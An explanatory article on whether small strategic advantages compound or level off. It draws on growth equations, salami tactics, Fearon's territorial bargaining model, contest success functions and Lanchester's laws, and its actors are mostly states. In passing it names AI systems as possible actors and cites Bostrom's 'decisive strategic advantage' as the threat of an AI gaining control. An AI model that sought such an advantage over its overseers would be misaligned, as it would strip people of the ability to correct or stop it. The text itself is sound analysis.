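# Do small strategic advantages compound or run into diminishing returns?

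## What does it mean for an advantage to compound?

A strategic advantage is a margin over rivals in resources, access or influence that helps an actor get its way against opposition. The actor may be a state, a company, a political faction or an AI system, and the margin may be slight, such as a strip of border land, a point of market share or a working password to someone else's network. An advantage compounds when each gain makes the next one larger or easier, so that the actor's lead over its rivals widens. It runs into diminishing returns when each gain is harder to win or yields less than the one before. It saturates when losses and resistance offset new gains while the actor is still short of control.

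Whether gains compound or level off matters most to the side that is losing. If they compound, a defender should resist early, while resistance takes little effort, even when the stakes look trivial. If they level off, the defender can let most small losses go, since fighting over each one wastes money and goodwill and occasionally starts a war over minor stakes.

Much of the modern argument dates from the Cold War. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling described a child whose parents forbid him to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling was illustrating salami tactics, or taking a large prize in slices that are each too small to be worth fighting over. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the phrase to the Hungarian Communist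 leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the 1940s of slicing away his rivals' parties. Schelling also thought the method could fail, and cited Soviet moves in Cuba as a case where the other side's patience had a limit. Realists in international politics put more weight on such limits because they expect states to arm and ally against any state that grows too strong. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the opposite possibility a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

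Resources are whatever an actor can use in a contest, such as money, soldiers, land or computing power. Access is the ability to reach something, such as a harbour, a computer system or a minister's office. Influence is the ability to change what other people decide. An actor can often turn one into another, for example by using money to buy access or access to gain influence, but how much it gets in return varies a great deal, and sometimes no exchange is possible.

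Control is a much stronger condition than any of these. An actor has control when the remaining actors, even combined, can no longer reverse its decisions. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) similarly tightens Bostrom's definition by requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. No fixed amount of any capability guarantees control. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Schelling made the same point about military force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, writing that how much is enough "depends on how much an opponent has."

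### Size, share and the chance of winning

People who argue about compounding often conflate three quantities that can move in different directions: an actor's holdings, its share of the total, and its chance of winning a contest.

Suppose one actor has 10 units of a resource and another has 9. If both double their holdings, the leader has 20 and the follower 18. The gap between them has doubled from 1 unit to 2, but the leader's relative share, meaning its fraction of what all the competitors hold, is still 52.6 per cent. A firm can therefore grow rapidly for a decade without increasing its relative share, if its competitors grow at the same rate.

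A side's chance of winning depends on how the contest turns resources into victory. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each side's chance from the resources both sides bring. If the contest works like a raffle, with each unit of resources a ticket, a side with 10 units against 9 has a 52.6 per cent chance of winning. If the larger side always wins, the side with 10 units is certain to win, and a one-unit lead is worth as much as a hundred-unit lead. In other contests, the difference in units matters more than the ratio, so the leader's chance of winning rises when both sides double their resources, even though its share of the total stays the same.

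Share does not decide every dealing between rivals either. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) examined competitions where winning matters more than doing well. It found that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation when there are only two states, but matters much less when there are more competitors. For control, though, share is what matters, because control depends on what the others could do together. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this to AI, observing that a state leading in a technology that spreads gradually, as in the Industrial Revolution, would not necessarily gain a decisive military edge.

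### A rule for growth

A simple rule separates growth that widens a lead from growth that preserves or erodes it:

rate of growth = k × (size)ⁿ

The number k sets the speed of growth, and the exponent n sets how growth depends on size. If an actor doubles in size, its growth doubles when n = 1, quadruples when n = 2, and rises by only about 41 per cent when n = 1/2. Biologists have used the rule to study how self-copying molecules might have competed before life began, and *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) gives its exact solution. For the actors with 10 and 9 units, and the same k for both, the rule produces the following (the units of time are arbitrary):

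| Exponent n | Speed k | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | any | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1.11 | 52.6% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 27.2 | 24.5 | 1.11 | 52.6% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 4 | 50 | 32.1 | 1.56 | 60.9% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 4.9 | 500 | 76.3 | 6.6 | 86.8% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 10 | 173.2 | 169 | 1.025 | 50.6% |

With n = 1, growth is exponential, as with compound interest, and the ratio stays at 1.11 for ever. Compound interest is how most people picture compounding, but it is the wrong model for rivalry because the leader's share doesn't grow when everyone grows at the same rate. Two savers who earn the same rate of interest both get rich, and the ratio between their savings stays the same.

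With n = 2, each unit yields more the more units the actor already has, and a one-unit lead becomes overwhelming, though most of the change comes late. The leader has only about 1.5 times as much as the follower at time 4, but more than six times as much at time 4.9. (The formula gives the leader an infinite holding at time 5, so in any real case the rule must stop applying before then.) With n = 1/2, the gap still grows, from 1 unit to more than 4, but the leader's share falls towards a half, so the two sides converge in relative terms.

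Rivals seldom have the same k, and the exponent n also determines how much a higher k helps. When n = 1, the actor with the higher k ends up with nearly everything, however small it was at the start. When n = 1/2, starting size stops mattering in the long run and everyone survives, but an actor with twice the k ends up with four times the holding. When n = 2, the actor with the larger product of k and starting size wins, so the follower with 9 units needs a k more than 11 per cent higher than the leader's to overtake. Being ahead protects an actor against a somewhat more efficient challenger only when n is above 1. Karev and Koonin repeat the biologists' labels for these outcomes: survival of the fittest for n = 1, survival of everybody for n below 1, and survival of the common for n above 1.

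When n is below 1, small actors are less safe than the simple rule implies. Under that rule, growth per unit rises without limit as an actor shrinks, so nobody can be driven out. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) treats that as a flaw in the mathematics. It models the chemistry that slows replicating molecules down, in which strands pair up and a paired strand cannot copy itself, and finds definite limits on how many types can coexist. It also adds one exponential grower to a population of slower-than-exponential ones. Every increase in the total population then goes to the exponential grower, even in cases where its copying rate is lower than its competitors'. Molecules are very different from states or firms, but the arithmetic carries over to some extent. Exponential growth helps a leader a great deal if its rivals are slowed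 by crowding that it escapes, but not if they grow exponentially too.

A leader with several rivals must outweigh all of them together to gain control. If the leader starts with 10 units and five rivals start with 9 each, with n = 2 and k = 0.02 as before, the leader holds 24 per cent of the total at time 4. It catches up with the five rivals combined only at about time 4.86, when each side has about 360 units. Until then, which is about 97 per cent of the time before the formula breaks down, the rivals would be the larger side if they united.

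### Losses and the S-shaped curve

So far nobody has lost anything. Real actors lose to friction, the costs of growth that no rival intends, such as distance, administration and decay. They also lose to counterbalancing, when rivals arm, ally or regulate to stop them. Suppose an actor gains in proportion to its size, but its losses rise with the square of its size:

rate of growth = k × size − c × (size)²

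While the actor is small, the squared term hardly matters and growth is close to exponential. As the actor gets bigger, losses catch up. Growth is fastest at half the final size and stops at a ceiling of k/c, so a plot of size against time is a stretched S, called the logistic curve. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, compares the logistic equation with one that has a plus sign in place of the minus, whose solution grows to infinity in finite time. The squared term is a negative feedback in the logistic equation, where it slows growth, and a positive feedback in the other, where it speeds growth up.

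An actor levels off if its losses rise faster with size than its gains, but if its gains rise faster, there is a tipping point above which it grows and below which it shrinks. For example, if gains are 0.02 times size squared and losses are 0.19 times size, the two balance at 9.5 units, so an actor with 10 grows and one with 9 shrinks. Below the tipping point, a small advantage is lost over time, so an actor that has made many small gains may end up with none of them.

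An outside observer cannot distinguish the early part of an S-curve from unlimited growth. If an actor starts with 10 units, then by the time pure exponential growth would have doubled them to 20, it has 19.98 under a ceiling of 10,000 and 19.8 under a ceiling of 1,000. No real measurement of power or influence is precise enough to detect these differences. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a statistical analysis, found that observations from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve leave the ceiling extremely uncertain. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, which covers the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, estimates of the final number of cases settled down only once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

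World population is one example. Yakovenko finds that from about 1700 to 2000 it followed the n = 2 curve, which would have reached infinity in 2030; forecasters had drawn a similar curve in 1960 and arrived at 2026. When the departure from the curve became visible depends on the measure. Yakovenko sees it in the totals after 2000, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates a growing divergence to the late 1970s. It was visible even earlier in the annual growth rate, which would have had to keep rising under n = 2. According to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020. Growth per unit held is therefore more useful to track than the total. The ceiling is still in dispute. Yakovenko's curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030, while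 the United Nations (2024) projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

A similar disagreement exists over AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. It reads the trend as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted an S-curve instead and forecast a plateau in the near future. Its curve fitted better than METR's, but it also had more adjustable parameters, which make a close fit easier. METR's chart showed no plateau by its last point, in May, when the rise still looked exponential according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

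### When small gains add up to control

Small gains add up to control only if they lead to further gains, they last, and opponents fail to respond in time.

For an advantage to compound, it must help the leader grow faster than its rivals, either because returns rise with size or because the leader has a source of growth that they lack. How long the advantage must last depends on how quickly it produces further gains. If stolen passwords work for a month, the intruder's access grows only if each one leads, on average, to more than one other within that month. Conquered land can last for centuries, but holding it is a continuing loss if the garrison costs more than the land yields.

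Timing is harder to judge, because opponents who are able to stop a leader may not be willing to. The five rivals in the example above could have stopped the leader for nearly the whole run, but at each moment they would have been fighting over a small gain. *Salami Tactics* models a state's decision whether to change the situation on the ground without its rival's consent. This tactic appeals most when retaliation would be very harmful, reversal is unlikely and further gains are possible, conditions close to the three requirements for control. It also helps if the move itself takes few resources and if the aggressor can ease the rival's fear of further moves.

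That fear makes the requirements conflict. A rival has more reason to fight over the first slice when each slice helps the aggressor take the next, and an aggressor who moves often and openly reveals its plans. Schelling suggested that a defender who cannot mark every boundary exactly might benefit from a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable", so that nobody can be sure which slice is small enough to take safely.

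## When do repeated small concessions end in elimination?

Schelling's child gets deeper into the water because no single step is worth a fight. Whether a state that keeps conceding this way loses everything depends on how each concession affects its ability to resist the next. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modeled this for two states dividing territory. The model treats war as a failure of bargaining, because fighting harms both sides and they would usually do better with some agreement they could have reached without it. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, say this view has displaced the older picture of states seeking victory.

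Fearon found that the weaker side generally concedes peacefully, and that whether the concessions stop depends mainly on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. Without a model, it is easy to argue for almost any other outcome. For example, the weaker side might foresee an endless series of demands and fight at the first one, or it might refuse to concede anything and, because the stronger side knows this, keep all its territory.

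### Why the weaker side accepts each slice

Two states, a proposer and a responder, share a territory of size 1. The proposer holds a share x, and the responder holds the rest. In each period the proposer sets a new division, which can be pictured as a grab that has already happened, and the responder either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole territory permanently, and both states suffer losses from the fighting.

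The proposer wins with probability p(x), where x is its share in the previous period. If the responder fights at once, the proposer has had no time to turn the new land into military strength. If the responder accepts, it faces a stronger proposer next time.

Both states know all of this, and both value a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff today, so a higher δ means more patience. In this example, δ = 0.9, and fighting a war subtracts c = 0.2 from the responder's payoff, a fifth of what the whole territory yields in one period. Each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, as in the raffle described earlier.

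Owning everything for ever is worth 10 (1 per period, discounted). From an even split, the responder has an even chance of winning it all by fighting, which is worth 4.8 after subtracting the cost of war. If the proposer takes a slice of 0.002, the responder keeps 0.498 for a period and can still fight in the next one, when fighting will be worth 4.78. The 0.498 plus the discounted value of the 4.78 is again 4.8, so the responder may as well accept. If the proposer took 0.01, accepting would be worth only 4.72 and the responder would fight.

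The proposer takes 0.002 each period. War would hurt the proposer too, so it never wants to demand more than the responder will tolerate. The responder loses all its territory over about 250 periods, even though fighting would not have left it better off in any of them.

The slice in this case is c(1 − δ)². A responder that finds war more costly loses bigger slices. The slices shrink quickly as patience increases, because (1 − δ) is squared. At δ = 0.99 the slice is a hundredth as large, and elimination from an even split takes 25,000 periods. By conceding, the responder gets one more period of peace and delays the cost of a war. The more it cares about the distant future, the less these benefits are worth compared with permanently worse odds.

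Fear of later demands makes the responder more stubborn. If land had no military value, the proposer would take 0.02 once and stop. When land has military value, the first slice is only a tenth as large, but the proposer always takes another.

### How much land moves the odds

In the example, each percentage point of territory added one point to the proposer's chance of winning. Suppose it adds b points instead:

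p(x) = (1 − b)/2 + b·x

The probability stays at 0 or 1 where the line would go beyond them. An even split still gives even odds, but a state with a third of the land wins 42 per cent of the time if b = 0.5, 33 per cent if b = 1 and 25 per cent if b = 1.5.

If the proposer always takes as much as the responder will accept, the division follows the path

x(t) = A + B·x(t − 1), with B = b/(1 − δ + δb)

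where A = [(1 − b)(1 − δ)/2 + c(1 − δ)²]/(1 − δ + δb). Unless b = 1, there is a resting point at which nothing changes:

x* = 1/2 + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

Each period multiplies the distance from the resting point by B. When b is below 1, so is B, and the division moves towards the resting point. When b is above 1, B is too, and the division moves away from it. With δ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the results are:

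| b | Resting point | Proposer starts with 0.40 | Starts with 0.50 | Starts with 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54, attracts | rises towards 0.54 | rises towards 0.54 | falls towards 0.54 |
| 1 | none | responder gone after 300 periods | after 250 | after 225 |
| 1.5 | 0.46, repels | proposer down to 0.02 after 48 periods | responder gone after 67 | after 43 |

At b = 0.5, the distance from 0.54 shrinks by about 9 per cent a period. Even a proposer with 80 per cent of the land gives some back, because it would win a war only 65 per cent of the time. The responder would rather take a 35 per cent chance of winning everything than settle for a fifth.

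At b = 1.5, the gap between the proposer's share and 0.46 grows by about 3.4 per cent a period. A proposer that starts at 0.55 gains slowly at first. Once it holds five sixths of the territory, the responder has no chance of winning a war and hands over the rest all at once to avoid the cost of fighting. A proposer that starts below 0.46 has to make concessions, even though it makes all the offers. It ends up with 2 per cent of the territory, which would cost the responder more to seize than it is worth. Fearon compares this with Paul Kecskemeti's 1958 observation that the losing side in a war often keeps some bargaining power after its forces have been destroyed.

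The dividing line is b = 1 because a state's demands depend on the gap between what it has and what it could expect from a war. At b = 0.5, a state that gains a point of territory gains only half a point in its odds, so the gap narrows and concessions satisfy it. At b = 1.5, its odds improve by a point and a half, so the gap widens and the state has more reason to demand land than before. Appeasement works in the first case and fails in the second, even if the two states have the same ambitions. Greater patience doesn't change the direction in which the division moves. With b = 1.5 and δ = 0.99, it still moves away from its resting point, but by only 0.3 per cent a period.

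Slicing alone is therefore poor evidence of compounding. At b = 0.5, a proposer that starts with 0.30 takes 0.022 in the first period and only 0.0036 in the twentieth, and it never gets past 0.54. At b = 1.5, a proposer that starts with 0.55 takes 0.0031 in the first period and 0.0059 in the twentieth, and it ends with everything. In the first period, the proposer that eventually stalls takes about seven times as much as the one that eventually takes everything. Whether the slices are growing or shrinking is more informative than their size, at least if nothing else changes in the meantime.

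### What makes the odds sensitive

Fearon calls the case with b above 1 "offense dominance" and the case with b below 1 "defense dominance". The names come from a long argument about whether military technology and geography favour attack, but in the model they refer only to whether turning resources into military strength has increasing or decreasing returns. The value of b is low if a small country can hold out well in mountains, behind fortifications or through guerrilla warfare, and high if a modest edge in resources usually decides a war.

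That is different from an advantage for whoever attacks. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model the attacker's advantage directly in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. They find that extra arms raise the chance of winning most when neither attack nor defence has the edge. When attackers have a very large edge, striking first matters more than having the bigger army, so a weapon that is very good for surprise attacks might lower b.

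An innovation that only one state has mastered changes the balance of power. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) discusses the tanks of the 1930s, which Germany had worked out how to use before other states did. Such a lead would raise a state's odds of winning a war however territory is divided, but it would not necessarily make those odds depend more on the next slice of territory.

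Measuring b is hard. Fearon thinks it is virtually impossible to add up the effects of all the weapons and doctrines of a period, so he proposes looking at how wars went over intervals of perhaps fifty years. Long wars of attrition with small changes in territory point to defense dominance, and short, decisive wars point to offense dominance. On this test, defense dominated in Europe from 1648 to 1789 and offense dominated from 1815 to 1914, but wars were rarer in the later period. Fearon's explanation is that leaders risk more by starting a decisive war, because they may lose their capital as well as some border land. The test works mostly in hindsight, so it is of limited use to a government facing a demand.

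The 1996 model predicts that small states should disappear when offense is dominant and that secession should be easier when defense is dominant. Fearon considers the long decline in the number of European states consistent with this, but admits the comparison is very rough. Bressler and colleagues give sharper examples. Japan stayed divided among warlords for over a century while large territories were hard to take and hold, then unified around 1600 after changes in military organisation and technology. Qin conquered the rest of China in nine years, helped by better siege methods. Both cases fit the idea that sensitive odds lead to concentration, but both countries unified through war, so they provide little evidence about elimination through peaceful concessions.

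### Other ways of bargaining

In Fearon's basic model, one state makes every offer. At b = 1, neither state would rather fight than keep what it has, so the land goes to whichever state makes the offers. If they swapped roles, the other state would be eliminated. The 250-period elimination is therefore much less robust than the results for b = 0.5 and b = 1.5.

For those, Fearon proves a more general result. A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the current division for ever. As long as both states can choose to fight in any period, a peaceful series of changes in one direction must favour the dissatisfied state. If it expected to lose ground, it would fight immediately, before its odds got worse.

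Suppose war costs both states 0.2. At b = 0.5, a state with less than 46 per cent of the land is dissatisfied, so peaceful changes lead back to the band between 46 and 54 per cent. At b = 1.5, a state with more than 54 per cent is dissatisfied, and peaceful changes lead to the elimination or near-elimination of the other. The outcome depends on the details of the bargaining only inside the band, where Fearon conjectures that a division would last if both states had to agree to any change.

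A weaker party at b = 1.5 therefore has reason to care a great deal about small losses near an even split. A good bargaining procedure can protect the division while it stays inside the band, but once the stronger side's share is outside, no procedure that leaves both sides free to fight will return the division to the band peacefully.

### When the responder fights

Peace depends on the proposer being able to make each concession as small as it likes, and on small concessions changing the odds only slightly. But a river line, a mountain pass or a ridge such as the Golan Heights can give whoever holds it a sudden military advantage. The proposer would like to promise not to exploit the advantage, but once it holds the ground it has every reason to break the promise. If the proposer is dissatisfied without the ground and the responder is patient enough, they fight.

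In Fearon's version, a jump in power of any size can be enough to cause war. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that this depends on how the model treats the losses from war. A one-off loss hardly matters to a very patient state. But if war permanently destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, the proposer's chance of winning has to jump by at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. If war destroys 20 per cent, the chance must rise by at least 25 percentage points, such as from 50 to 75 per cent. Powell considers jumps of that size less plausible, which seems right for most concessions of a river or ridge. In general, states fight when power is about to shift by more than they would save by avoiding war.

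Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin demanded ground of this strategic kind from Finland. According to the political scientist Todd Sechser, he wanted a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian isthmus and islands in the Gulf of Finland, and hoped to get them without a war. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. A jump in Soviet military advantage may be part of the explanation. Fearon lists Finland among small states that fought when defeat looked nearly certain, and suggests that such states may be protecting a reputation or hoping a major power will intervene.

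War can also break out when territory changes hands only in fixed blocks. Fearon finds that sufficiently patient states then fight whenever one of them is dissatisfied, and leave the border alone otherwise. Moderate imbalances are dangerous, while near equality and extreme inequality are peaceful. Powell objects that indivisible prizes aren't a separate cause of war, because there is still some agreement that both states prefer to fighting, but they can't commit to keeping it.

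Border fortifications make the next slice of territory a much bigger loss for the defender, so the defender's threat to fight over it is more believable. That may keep the border where it is if the other side is content with its share, but if the other side is dissatisfied, the fortifications can lead to war instead of a slow retreat.

### Arms deals, hidden aims and third states

States can sometimes bargain over military strength directly. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that if they can trade weapons separately from land, there is no war however quickly power shifts, because the rising state can give up enough strength to make its promises believable. One historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Such a deal could also remove a jump in the odds, for instance if a state acquired a strategic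 ridge on condition that the ridge stayed demilitarised.

Peace is harder to keep when the land itself is the source of strength. Chadefaux finds that Fearon's peaceful result can then fail if the two states differ in patience and the odds are steep. The danger arises when the declining state cares about the future and the rising state doesn't, because the rising state won't make large concessions today in return for later gains. A rising state may also make itself a less attractive target. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) models a trade conflict in which the rising state keeps a costly trade barrier because it reduces what the declining state could gain by starting a trade war early.

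The states in Fearon's model also know each other's aims and costs, which real governments rarely do. Powell describes the British and French concessions of the 1930s as attempts to find out what would satisfy Hitler. More information didn't prevent war. Britain became more willing to fight as it grew confident that nothing it could accept would satisfy him, and a few days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of "accommodating him". Powell also includes a cost that Fearon's model leaves out, the military spending needed to preserve the status quo. If that spending is heavy and permanent, a state may prefer to fight one war.

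Better information about arms programmes does seem to help prevent war. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a model by Monteiro and Alexandre Debs in which a state considers an investment that would greatly increase its power. If rivals can see the decision, the state expects them to attack first, so it doesn't invest. In the model, preventive war happens only when rivals are unsure whether the state has invested. By the same logic, gains that a rival can't observe are more likely to lead to war than gains it can.

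The largest omission from Fearon's model is other states. Fearon acknowledges that coalitions could change the outcome in a world of many states, and even without alliances a third state alters what a concession is worth. Chadefaux (2009), in *Negotiating Power*, considers a state that deals first with one neighbour and then with another, using what it gained from the first. The state goes to war with the first neighbour only if returns are increasing, so that taking all of that neighbour's land helps against the second by more than twice as much as taking half. Large but constant returns aren't enough. Odds of victory that are sensitive to small gains can therefore let peaceful concessions continue until a state is eliminated, without giving any state a reason to fight for future power.

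Chadefaux's main historical case is Spain's war against the Dutch revolt from 1568 to 1648. In 1574 the Spanish commander wrote that "there would not be time or money enough in the world" to retake the rebel towns by force at the current pace. Spain kept fighting largely because its ministers expected that if it lost the Netherlands, it would lose Lombardy and Naples next. Rebels in Naples did later cite the Dutch example. But Spain still held Milan and Naples half a century after it recognised Dutch independence in 1648, so the concession did not cause the collapse the ministers had feared. Fighting for eighty years may have deterred other revolts, but it was very expensive, and the losses it was meant to prevent might never have happened.

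## Does winning one fight make the next easier to win?

A state that conquers a neighbour has more to fight with next time, but each war also carries some risk of losing everything. Whether a run of wars leaves the leader better off on average depends on how reliably the larger side wins.

### How much an edge is worth

The most widely used contest success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied competition for political favours. If A brings a units of resources to a fight and B brings b units, then

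A's chance of winning = a^γ / (a^γ + b^γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) measures decisiveness, or how strongly an edge in resources affects the outcome. At γ = 0 every fight is a coin toss, and at γ = 1 it works like the raffle described earlier. As γ grows, the larger side becomes almost certain to win. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) describes a derivation in which each side's performance is its arms multiplied by a random factor, and a higher γ means less randomness. Near an even split of a fixed territory, γ equals b in Fearon's bargaining model, which is how many percentage points each extra percentage point of territory adds to a side's chance of winning.

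Suppose a state with 3 units fights one with 2, and the winner takes all 5. At γ = 2 the richer state wins 9 times in 13, so it expects to end up with 3.46 units and gains on average by fighting. At γ = 0.5 it wins 55 per cent of the time and expects only 2.75, so it is better off at peace, while the poorer state gains on average by attacking. At γ = 1 neither state expects to gain or lose.

If the richer state then fights three more neighbours with 2 units each, its chances are:

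| Fight | Units held before it | Chance at γ = 2 | Chance at γ = 1 | Chance at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| Second | 5 | 86% | 71% | 61% |
| Third | 7 | 92% | 78% | 65% |
| Fourth | 9 | 95% | 82% | 68% |
| All four | | 53% | 27% | 15% |
| Expected final holding | | 5.8 | 3 | 1.6 |

Winning makes the next fight easier at every value of γ shown. But at γ = 0.5, the odds improve too slowly to make up for the repeated risk, and the state's expected final holding is little more than half of what it started with. At γ = 2, its expected final holding is nearly double, and most of the risk comes in the first fight.

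This assumes that attackers and defenders fight on equal terms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a version of the formula that favours one side. If a defender would win 60 per cent of fights between equal forces, a state attacking with 3 units has only a 60 per cent chance of beating a defender with 2 at γ = 2, and its expected gain disappears.

Tullock's formula also implies that a side with no forces loses everything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative based on the difference between the two sides' forces instead of their ratio, under which a side with no forces can still keep part of the prize. He thought it suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. In one of his examples, the side that values the prize less stops fighting and still keeps about 7 per cent of it.

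Nobody has measured γ well. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any contest success function. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch could not find clear evidence either in their 2017 working paper, *The Strategy of Conquest* (published in 2021). They cite Clausewitz's view, drawn from the Napoleonic wars, that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost. Taken literally, that suggests γ is at least 4, since an army twice as large wins 94 per cent of the time when γ is 4. But Clausewitz was writing about armies in battle, and a state with twice the wealth may not be able to get twice the army to the battlefield.

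### Why numbers can count twice

Equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 give one reason to expect a high γ. His linear law describes soldiers fighting one against one, as in a narrow pass. Each side loses men at the same rate, so an army of 300 that destroys an army of 200 has 100 men left.

If every soldier can shoot at any enemy, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting. A larger army then benefits twice, because it does more damage and spreads the damage it receives over more men. Under the resulting square law, the difference between the squares of the two armies' sizes stays constant during the battle. With 300 men against 200, the difference is 90,000 − 40,000 = 50,000, so when all 200 men in the smaller army have been killed, the larger army has about 224 left (the square root of 50,000) and has lost about 76.

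Those 224 survivors could then beat a second army of 200 and have 100 left. If the two smaller armies had combined first, their 400 men would have beaten the 300. Under the linear law, the 300 lose whether they fight the two armies separately or together, and 100 enemies survive either way. An army therefore gains by fighting its enemies one at a time only if its strength rises faster than its numbers.

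Lanchester's equations leave out luck, so the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer treats them as the extreme case of Tullock's formula, where γ is infinite. But even under the square law, the winner is smaller after each battle, and what was left of the army of 300 would lose to a third army of 200. For victories to compound, the winner has to replace its losses, for example by recruiting from the territory it has taken.

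Real battles seem less clear-cut. Hirshleifer cites Trevor Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which generally found increasing returns to extra forces up to a point near parity and diminishing returns after that. Parity did not fall exactly at equal numbers, which Dupuy attributed to the German army being more effective for its size. These results support the idea that a slight edge matters most between near equals, but they fall well short of showing that the larger side is certain to win.

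### Why the poorer side may catch up

So far, each side has put all its resources into the fight. Usually a state or faction has to divide them between fighting and producing, and the poorer side has less to lose by fighting. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer contenders therefore put a larger share of their resources into conflict and often improve their position relative to richer ones.

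In the model, each side splits its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and Tullock's formula divides the pool according to how much each side put into fighting. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022), a reimplementation of the model, sets out the equations. In the simplest version, the pool is the sum of the two sides' outputs.

Moving one unit from production to fighting then shrinks the pool by one unit, whichever side does it. The side with the smaller share of the pool bears less of that loss, so it has more reason to keep adding to its forces. The two sides stop adding forces only when they have put the same amount into fighting.

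With holdings of 3 and 2 and γ = 1, each side spends 1.25 on fighting, which is 62 per cent of the poorer side's resources and 42 per cent of the richer side's. They split the remaining 2.5 units equally, so the richer side loses its lead. Both are worse off than if they had produced in peace and kept their own output.

The catching up fails when the poorer side runs out of resources. A more decisive contest gives both sides more reason to fight, until the poorer side has committed everything and the richer side can outspend it. Solving the simplest version for three pairs of holdings gives these limits:

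| Starting holdings | Incomes are equal up to | Incomes are more unequal than holdings above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | γ = 18 | γ ≈ 20 |
| 3 and 2 | γ = 4 | γ ≈ 6.2 |
| 3 and 1 | γ = 1 | γ ≈ 3.4 |

When both sides had to commit everything, any γ above 1 favoured the richer one. When they can choose how much to commit, a small lead is the hardest kind to extend. A side with 9 units can match a side with 10 almost until it is exhausted, so the lead widens only if the contest is extremely decisive. A rival that is far behind reaches its limit much sooner.

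The paradox of power has some laboratory support. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998), Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects and observed it. The effect depends on the richer side having better uses for its resources than fighting, so it protects the poorer side less against a rival that cares only about winning and would commit everything to the fight.

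### From one fight to a single ruler

Dziubiński and colleagues model wars among many kingdoms as a game. Each kingdom has some resources and borders certain others. In each round, a randomly chosen ruler can stay at peace or attack a series of neighbours. The winner of each fight takes the loser's whole kingdom and so gains access to new neighbours. The game ends when everyone chooses peace or one ruler is left.

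A contest is "rich rewarding" if the richer side expects to gain from a fight, and "poor rewarding" if the poorer side does. In Tullock's formula, a contest is rich rewarding when γ is above 1 and poor rewarding when γ is below 1.

In a rich-rewarding contest, one ruler ends up with everything if a chain of borders connects all the kingdoms. The richest ruler can always find an order of attack in which it is stronger than each opponent it meets, so it expects to gain from every fight and never wants to stop. The other rulers know that an attack is coming and that waiting means facing a bigger enemy, so while three or more kingdoms remain, even the poorest ruler attacks as soon as it can.

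When γ = 2, a ruler does better by attacking than by waiting. If three kingdoms have 2 units each, a ruler who fights the other two one after the other has a 40 per cent chance of taking everything, compared with 20 per cent for one who lets them fight first and then faces the winner. A ruler also does better by attacking weak neighbours before strong ones, unless a strong neighbour blocks the way to several weak ones.

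The kingdom that starts richest does not always win. A kingdom with 3 units of resources can beat a neighbour with 2 and then take on a kingdom with 4, but if its only neighbour has 4, it has no weaker kingdom to beat first. In calculations with ten kingdoms, fighting tended to shift expected resources from the richest and poorest kingdoms towards the middle. When Dziubiński and colleagues allowed only one attack per turn, the richest kingdom gained most, probably because a lucky rival could no longer conquer all the others before the richest had a turn.

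The connections between kingdoms also limit the size of an empire, because a ruler can expand only from one neighbour to the next. Dziubiński and colleagues suggest that desert, forest, ocean and the Tibetan Plateau hemmed in the Qin empire in China. Better ships or weapons can raise this limit by creating new connections. Levine and Modica, in *Conflict Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, also find that a single power tends to dominate when outsiders have little influence.

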